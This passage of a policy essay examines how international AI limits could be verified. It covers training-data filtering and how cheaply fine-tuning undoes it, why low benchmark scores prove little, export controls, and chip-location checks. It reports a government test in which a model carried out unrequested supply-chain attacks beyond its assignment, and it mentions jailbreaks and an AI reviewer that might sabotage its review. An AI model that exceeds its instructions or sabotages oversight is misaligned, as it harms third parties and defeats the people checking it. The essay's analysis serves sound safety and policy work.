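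The world would also lose the benefits of any models the treaty prevented. Scher and colleagues concede this, and add that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They reply that existing models would remain available and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Readers who think extinction is far less likely, or who expect AI to cure major diseases soon, will weigh the tradeoff differently.

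The drawbacks of the limits depend on how long they last. MIRI's draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They would lift it after researchers had spent many years building a record of solving the control problem. Finke instead recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. The parties would then raise the limit in steps as developers met those conditions. He acknowledges that companies might spend the fixed period preparing to race as soon as it ended.

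The draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. Finke suggests four months because a country outside the treaty might catch up in that time, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. The longer period protects the remaining parties better, but governments may be more willing to join if they can leave quickly.

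Some of the lost benefits come from using computing power as the proxy, since the same limit applies to a drug discovery model and to a general model that could help with an attack. The draft's exemptions for medicine and other safe uses are meant to reduce this loss, but the technical body would have to judge what a model is for and whether it could do anything else before granting one.

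## Models limited by domain: biology, cyber attack and AI research

The parties could limit what models can do in particular domains instead of limiting training computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives an example of such a rule, meant to keep developers from building AI that can do AI research by itself. At most 5% of a model's training data could be computer code, and the finished model would have to score below a set mark on tests of AI research.

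Inspectors can measure how much code is in a model's training data, but nobody knows how much skill a given amount produces. A test measures the skill more directly, but its result depends on how well the testers elicit that skill. Scher combines the two checks. His 5% figure is an illustration and is not based on research.

### What a cap on code limits

Language models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a developer has 50 billion tokens of code and 450 billion tokens of other text. Code is 10% of the data, twice the 5% cap. To comply, the developer could delete about half of the code, or keep all of it and add 500 billion tokens of other text. Adding text roughly doubles the compute needed for training, so a FLOP limit would make this harder, but a cap on the number of code tokens would prevent it.

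Five per cent can also be a lot of code. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, a modest number today, it is 27.5 billion tokens, and models can learn a skill from much less. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from English pages that happened to contain a few French phrases. Developers could also choose the most instructive code so that the model learns more from each token.

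A cap like this would probably slow a model's learning without stopping it. For dangerous biology, researchers have tried to remove the material completely. Their experiments are the best evidence so far of what controlling training data can achieve.

### Models that never read about pathogens

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of a language model's training data would keep it ignorant of the subject. They trained several models from scratch, with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

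The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. The second stage used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

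To test what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge closely related to weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

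Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving the rest of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They were slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other sciences.

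MIRI's draft assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold each year. At that rate, developers would need about eight years to make up a 7,000-fold handicap and three years to make up a 30-fold one. Eight years is nearly twice as long as the draft's training limits would last, but the delay would be that long only if the model cannot get the missing knowledge in some other way.

The effect of filtering also grows with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found this for text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found it for models that read the amino acid sequences of proteins, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the data. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation changes a protein. With the filter, the gain from size was 36%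 of normal for viral proteins and 99% for all others.

Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the family that includes influenza, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well with the filter as without it. The unfiltered models may have learned little about influenza that a filter could remove, but either way the average would give little reassurance to a government worried about a flu pandemic.

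Biology is still comparatively well suited to this kind of limit. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general habits such as toxic language. Much of dangerous biology is precise knowledge of this kind. In a report on automated AI research, the American think tank IFP adds that a lack of information and practical know-how holds back attackers more than defenders, who mostly lack factories and stockpiles. If so, keeping this knowledge out of a model would hinder attackers more than defenders.

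However, a strict filter discards a lot of harmless science along with the dangerous part, and vaccine designers need models that understand viruses. It is also uncertain how much danger the filter removes. According to IFP, tests up to mid-2025 had found no significant effect of AI on novices' ability to make biological weapons, but models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

### What an hour of training restores

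Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on dangerous material. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This is a large improvement, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that such an attack costs less than $100, and O'Brien and colleagues say that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

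They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing time. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless, and genuinely dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable when applied to written instructions, but it does not hold for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of undoing their own filter by training the filtered models further on the missing proteins until these models matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, the model with 3 billion weights, took 1.4 to 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, and cost $47 to $79.

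These figures amount to a breakout time, like the one analysts calculated for Iran's uranium. A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft would leave unregulated, could restore the capability in about an hour. The computation is also about 400 times smaller than the draft's reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP. The computation needed rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. But "restored" here refers to scores on laboratory benchmarks, and nobody has worked out how those scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

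A filtered model regained some of its lost skill without any forbidden data. The researchers trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The filtered model still performed worse than an unfiltered one that had received the same extra training, so the filter still had some effect.

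A model can also look up information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, and models with both safeguards mostly failed to answer even with the passage. No combination of defences held when the models were both trained further and given the passage.

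O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the passage doesn't need the model to read it out. That argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a model that can find 40 papers and work out how their methods fit together. A certificate for a filtered model would therefore have to state whether the model may use a search engine and which sources it may search.

If training that takes little compute can undo a filter, the parties may do better to control the data as well. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models mostly needed data from a virus family to become good at that family, which suggests that withholding such data would work. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), further training on human viruses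 helped the model predict other human viruses it had not seen. The paper proposes limiting access to a narrow set of newly created data. Restricting only new data is sensible, since nobody can withdraw data that is already published.

### Checking what a model has read

A developer that used forbidden data would show inspectors a different, permitted dataset. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), a good check must accept a truthful report of the training data and almost always reject a false one. Inspectors could retrain the whole model on the reported data and compare the results, but this would take as much compute as the original training, and a usable method must take far less.

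*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save the code, the training data in the order it was used, and snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. They would give inspectors hashes of these files, so that any later changes could be detected. A cluster that both sides trust could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training, without showing inspectors the data or the weights. If training on the recorded data leads from one snapshot to the next, that part of the record is probably genuine.

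Such a record suits a cap on code well. If inspectors draw 10,000 random passages and 5% are code, the true share is almost certainly between about 4.5% and 5.5%. The larger errors would come from the program that decides what code is. A program that finds 90% of the code but also mistakes 2% of other text for code would report 6.4% for a developer exactly at the cap:

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 6.4\%$$

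The parties could correct for this if they measured the program's error rates on an agreed sample first.

To verify a ban on pathogen data, inspectors would have to run the filter over all the data, because a sample would probably miss a few forbidden documents, just as it would miss a few forbidden answers. This is feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered their entire dataset in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, but the jointly trusted cluster would have to be large enough to run the filter.

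A training record can be accurate but leave out earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains a model on private data, then on the approved data, and records only the second stage. Inspectors could require the developer to generate the starting weights from a random number that both sides agreed on, so that the model starts with no knowledge.

Training after the record ends is a bigger problem. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof for it. The developer commits to a list of permitted data, and each update to the model comes with a proof that it used only data from the list and followed the agreed procedure. The protocol combines these proofs into one short proof. This could establish how a particular model file was produced, but it could not stop the developer from secretly training a copy on other data.

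Rules on training data can also miss the source of a skill. For example, another AI could write plain-English lessons on designing experiments, which would teach research without containing much code. Scher suggests limiting AI-generated text, which inspectors could look for with detection software. He thinks methods for verifying training data need more research before anyone can use them.

### Why a low score proves little

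Even if the parties solve the problems of confidential testing and joint calibration and can run any test they like, test results will be better at revealing violations than at confirming compliance. A score above the mark shows that the model has broken the limit, but a score below it is much weaker evidence that the model is within the limit.

Say that inspectors ask a model ten times to complete a difficult research task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of ten failures is $(1-p)^{10}$. This stays above 5% as long as

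$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a success rate of about one in four. The table shows how slowly the highest compatible rate falls as trials are added. The last column assumes that the model has this highest rate and that someone misusing it can try 100 times.

| Trials, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
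|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Inspectors would need about 5,800 failures in a row to bring the last column down to 5%. They could run that many trials of a short quiz question, but hardly of a research project that takes days.

Even 5,800 failures would set a bound only for one way of running the model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles, using two *harnesses* (software that connects a model to its task). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. If a treaty had set the limit at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra was legal.

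METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a similar difficulty in June 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust.

More trials with the same harness would not reveal such an error, just as adding seismic stations did not correct a wrong assumption about the rock under Semipalatinsk. Models may also score below their real ability. Scher concludes that nobody can currently set an upper bound on what a model can do.

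Inspectors can still make a low score more informative by trying hard to raise it. Scher expects tests under an agreement to include further training of the model. *Deep Ignorance* argues for this because a model that stays ignorant through many kinds of tampering probably lacks the knowledge altogether. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2's internal layers and answers, before and after further training. A model's internal layers may hold information that its answers don't reveal.

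The treaty could build this effort into its limit, for example by requiring that a competent team with a fixed budget and three months fail to get the model above the mark. That would still not be an upper bound, but a government would know roughly how much work a violator would need to do.

### Cyber attack: the same skill on both sides

Some of the most alarming test results are in cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra in simulated computer networks, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

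If the rate were 6.3%, a laboratory that ran only ten trials would have about an even chance of seeing no such attack. Nobody had requested the attacks, so these percentages also depend on both the model's ability and its tendency to go beyond its instructions. A user who asked for an attack might succeed more often.

Domain limits are poorly suited to cyber attack, because finding a weakness in a program is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it. A model that knew nothing about weaknesses would probably also write less secure software. IFP wants governments and companies to use advanced models to find and fix flaws in widely used code, and to translate hundreds of millions of lines of it into a safer programming language. A strict limit would rule out much of this work.

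The ceiling would be worse still if one capable country stayed outside the treaty. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months and that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. On those figures, defenders can use better tools than most attackers for a short period. A treaty that gave up this advantage would need very good evidence that nobody else was building the same tools. Limiting who may use a capable model seems to me more promising in this domain than trying to make the model incapable.

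### Research on AI itself

The overlap is greatest in AI research. The code that trains a dangerous model may differ from the code that trains a spam filter mainly in scale, and research on making AI safer uses the same skills as research on making it stronger. Under the 5% cap, a model might be worse at all programming, including programming unrelated to AI.

Drafters therefore have to say which research they mean. Like MIRI's draft, a treaty article published by If Anyone Builds It restricts research on better training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient chips. It also covers research on training methods for consumer hardware, AI that does not rely on machine learning, and better ways to manufacture AI chips.

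A new agency would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. It could revise these classifications as the field develops. The agency would need this flexibility because nobody can list next year's methods, but researchers would be unsure whether a legal project would still be legal a few months later.

Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher cites a study that found developers had worked out about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to notice.

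One of Scher's 28 possible checks takes advantage of this. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A team that invented a better method on eight hidden chips could not use it on a large declared cluster without showing it to the inspectors. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, although it does not cover large hidden clusters.

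Inspectors could also look for unexplained capability gains. If a treaty has frozen both computing power and research, new models should not be much better than old ones of the same size. A clear improvement would suggest that someone had broken one of the rules. Inspectors would compare two models under the same conditions rather than measure one against an absolute ceiling, so some elicitation errors might cancel out. But researchers cannot yet predict well how much a given change in training will improve a model, and Scher would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

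The other checks of this kind concern code and finished models. An AI reviewer could read all the code at a company and report only whether it found banned research, which would protect trade secrets. Its makers would have to ensure that programmers could not trick it and that it would not sabotage the review. On declared chips, similar software could read users' prompts and a model's responses, and flag research on AI. Or the chips could run only models on an approved list. Scher admits that the closest precedent for such a list, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record.

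Checks on finished models matter more as AI takes over research. At present, a secret project needs people as well as chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could help advance the field, few enough to interview or watch. Criminal penalties would deter many of them, and he guesses that total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Once a model can do the research itself, a hidden data centre needs hardly any staff, so there are few potential whistleblowers. Scher therefore wants to prevent such models from existing at all, but neither half of his 5% rule can yet guarantee this.

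### Proposals to pace automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have since said they would support managing the pace of development.

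The letter does not specify what pacing would involve. IFP, which examined the letter's claims, proposes a conditional version. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as making models safer or putting existing ones to use. This is a graded limit on an activity, and AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today.

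The evidence that such a limit is needed is mixed. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Yet automated research has not clearly sped up AI progress so far. Anthropic's own tests suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP thinks that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, or that a shortage of data could slow it.

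Others doubt that anyone should slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Associated Press reported that President Trump promised the same month never to "stifle" AI. IFP shares some of the concern about slowing down, because it could delay new medicines and economic growth, but it argues that if a crisis came and there was no plan, the response might be cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

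A threshold for automated research would be even harder to verify than a test score. Verification would depend on facts such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how often a person reviews the results, which companies keep in their own records and have few legal duties to publish. By an optimistic count, only about 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. IFP warns that without better tools, an agreement to pace AI could in practice mean stopping it, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off more easily than they can tell one kind of research from another.

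IFP therefore proposes a contest. Teams from companies and national AI institutes would each get a small cluster, sign mock agreements about its use, and install their own monitoring equipment. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. If the organisers recorded how many violations were caught, governments would have a measured rate of catching deliberate cheating, which they now lack for almost every method described here.

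## Access limited by country and user: export controls and restricted model releases

Without a treaty, the United States already decides which countries may buy advanced chips, and AI companies decide which customers may use their strongest models. No other state has agreed to these limits or has a right to check them. But people with a lot of money at stake have tried to get around some of them, so the limits are better evidence of how graded access works in practice than a draft treaty is.

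### Three tiers of countries

The broadest of these limits never took effect. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises.

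| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | No caps |
| Middle group | About 120 | A cap for each country |
| Adversaries | Including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | None |

The White House put the cap at about 50,000 advanced chips per country. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s running at half speed would take about 23 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the rule also controlled a model's weights. The cap therefore did more to limit how many such models a country could train and run than to stop it from training one.

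Companies could get more chips for data centres that the Bureau had approved in advance. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of approval, both with conditions on security and access. A "universal" approval let a company build in many countries but limited how it spread its computing power, with at most 7% in any one country of the middle group. A "national" approval covered a single country and had its own quota.

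Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the control on weights applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Published weights did not require a license.

The Bureau could check some of these limits better than others. It could add up the chips it had licensed for each country, but export filings record what a seller has shipped, and the buyer can move the chips afterwards. Approved data centres gave it better evidence because their operators have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Inspectors can compare these logs with the chips in the racks. For model weights, the Bureau would have depended almost entirely on the developer, since customs officers don't see file transfers and only the developer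 knows for certain how much computation went into training.

Nobody found out how well these checks worked. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The second objection would apply to any agreement that sorts countries into groups, though a country that has negotiated its own place may resent it less. The formal rescission came 18 months later, as part of a new rule about renting chips.

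### Chips that stay put and work for someone else

A company in China that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), rules from October 2023 banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. An inspector visiting their data centres could have found every chip where its licence required, even if customers in Beijing were using them remotely.

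The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this use. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Because the rule is based on ownership, it treats a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore as Chinese, but not a French firm with Chinese engineers.

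The limit is 12 million units of the Bureau's measure of chip performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At half speed, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and more than four years to reach $10^{26}$. The rule therefore leaves enough compute for a good deal of research, but probably not enough to train a leading model.

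A customer might try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several providers. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as a single unit. But each provider sees only its own part of the customer's work, so it may not know that its data centre is linked to others.

The Bureau relies mainly on suppliers to check compliance. They must find out whether a data centre's customers are owned directly or indirectly by restricted companies, and keep records. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows about a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As with the bomber rule in SALT II, the burden of proof falls on the party that has the information. Ownership records are still only as reliable as the company registers behind them,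 and people can exploit this by setting up shell companies.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre in Thailand that installed its chips lawfully would need American permission if it started serving a Chinese company two years later, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see online, would be particularly hard to verify. Restricted companies may rent any amount of computing power for these systems, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The same chips can run both, so the exception depends on a declared purpose, much as the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars did.

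The rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever their use, if they are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report every month. The United States thus again sorts countries into several tiers, though it chose the new middle tier for its smuggling risk.

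The Bureau may lack the legal power to enforce parts of the rule. It used to advise that its controls did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend them to such rentals, which Congress has not passed. It now maintains that the 2023 rules already covered them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put similar restrictions into the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet become law.

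Nvidia may have set a limit before the government did. The Financial Times reported in November that the company had told cloud providers to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's staff gave this instruction only orally, and the company has not confirmed it. An older American rule already required a licence where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, so a 49% cap would keep providers just under that threshold. An unwritten limit is almost impossible for outsiders to verify because they cannot establish what it requires.

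### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Rules about rented chips still depend on the chips being where their owners say they are. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The inspectors apparently counted the servers without switching any on, which could have revealed the replicas.

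Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to check exports that governments could introduce within about a year. One of the more unusual checks is to pick chips at random by serial number and have their owners deliver them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chip was secretly in China would have trouble delivering it in time. The disruption would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

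A cheaper method uses signal delay to check a chip's location. A trusted *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key that only it should have and sends back. The server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 204,000 km per second, according to *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a paper on internet cables. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds. The signal has gone there and back, so the length of fibre to the chip is at most

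$$d = \frac{204{,}000 \times 0.005}{2} = 510 \text{ km}$$

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip there would need at least about 20 milliseconds to respond to a landmark in Singapore through fibre, and more than 13 milliseconds even over a radio link at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that responds in less than 13 milliseconds is therefore not in China, but it could be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. The checker needs landmarks in other places to narrow the area down. The response time to each landmark limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

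A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip may be in Hainan, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur with its traffic taking a roundabout route. As the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method can rule out a chip being farther away than it should be. An honest owner with a bad connection would fail the check and have to prove the chip's location another way.

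Drawing the circle from the speed of light in fibre is safer than using the usual speed of internet traffic, which is much lower, although the larger circle is less useful near a border. If checkers assume half the speed of light in fibre, the 5-millisecond answer seems to come from within 255 km, but an evader with a direct private cable could be twice that far away.

An error in a landmark's recorded position would also distort the result. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used public measurement points as landmarks to locate rented chips, and one of the 169 that responded was clearly not where its operator had registered it. Comparison with the other landmarks exposed the mistake, but it might not if an adversary controlled several of them.

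The most serious attack would be to steal the chip's key. Someone with a laboratory could try to extract the key from a chip in China and put it in a small device in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every delay check on time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The delay check also works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse.

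Verifying the location of chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia has a related product called Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location partly from network delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

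The tool is also less independent than an inspector would want. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

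American law does not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, one of the measures headed for the defence bill in December 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting diverted chips, which could be signal delay, inspections or statements by companies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes two criticisms that seem fair. The March 2026 version of the bill refers to "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, and it gives the department up to a year to impose its first requirements.

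The chip industry's main trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment. Its announcement two weeks later makes the feasibility objection hard to sustain, at least for ordinary customers, though nobody has shown that the method would work against a government trying to defeat it.

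Under an international agreement, neither side would accept chip-location data that only the other side's company can produce. China and the United States could each run landmark servers and compare the results, since a chip can respond to two servers as easily as one. Both would still have to trust the key inside the chip, which an American company installed.

### A model closed to foreigners

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to finished models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei on 12 June that the controls now covered two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign nationals inside it. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

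Anthropic could in principle have complied by checking every user's nationality, but it had no quick way to do so. An account shows an email address and a payment card, and a business customer may have thousands of employees behind one connection. That evening it switched both models off for everyone, so a limit meant for foreigners also blocked Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

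The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government was apparently worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Another company claimed to have found one, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and concerned certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, and that the government had not provided detailed written evidence.

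Anthropic released Fable 5.1, an updated version of Fable, on 1 September, as 9to5Mac reported, less than three months after the order.

A rival company reported the weakness, the government acted on the report, and the developer disputed how much the weakness mattered, with no neutral party to judge the dispute. Any safeguard will fail against some requests, so an agreement that relied on safeguards would have to specify how many failures are too many and who counts them. Without those rules, a model could be shut down over a single successful jailbreak or stay in use after a hundred.

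### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of graded access by user. Anthropic offered essentially one model in two versions with different safeguards, and Fable 5 had stronger limits on cyber security work. In the system card for both, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

OpenAI divided its users in a similar way when it began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber attack abilities, although OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested an early version with the filters off, and its results show which abilities the filters block.

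Companies enforce such divisions with identity checks, usage logs and refusals. An outside inspector would find them very different to verify.

| Control | What the company learns | What an outsider can check without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who opened the account | Almost nothing |
| Usage logs | What each account asked, and when | Almost nothing |
| Refusals | Which requests the model turns down | A good deal, with an ordinary account |

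An identity check verifies only the person who opened the account, and that person can lend the password to a colleague or have it stolen. A company can use logs to spot signs of this, such as a tester who normally works office hours in London suddenly sending 10,000 requests at night, and ask for an explanation. But because the company writes the log, an inspector cannot tell whether it is complete without an independent record of the chips' work, such as one from the devices that Baker and colleagues propose placing on the links between chips.

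Refusals are easier to verify because inspectors can try the forbidden requests themselves, and thousands of ordinary users do so every day out of curiosity. From these tests, inspectors can establish that the public version refuses, say, 99.5% of a list of questions, but not who has the version that doesn't refuse.

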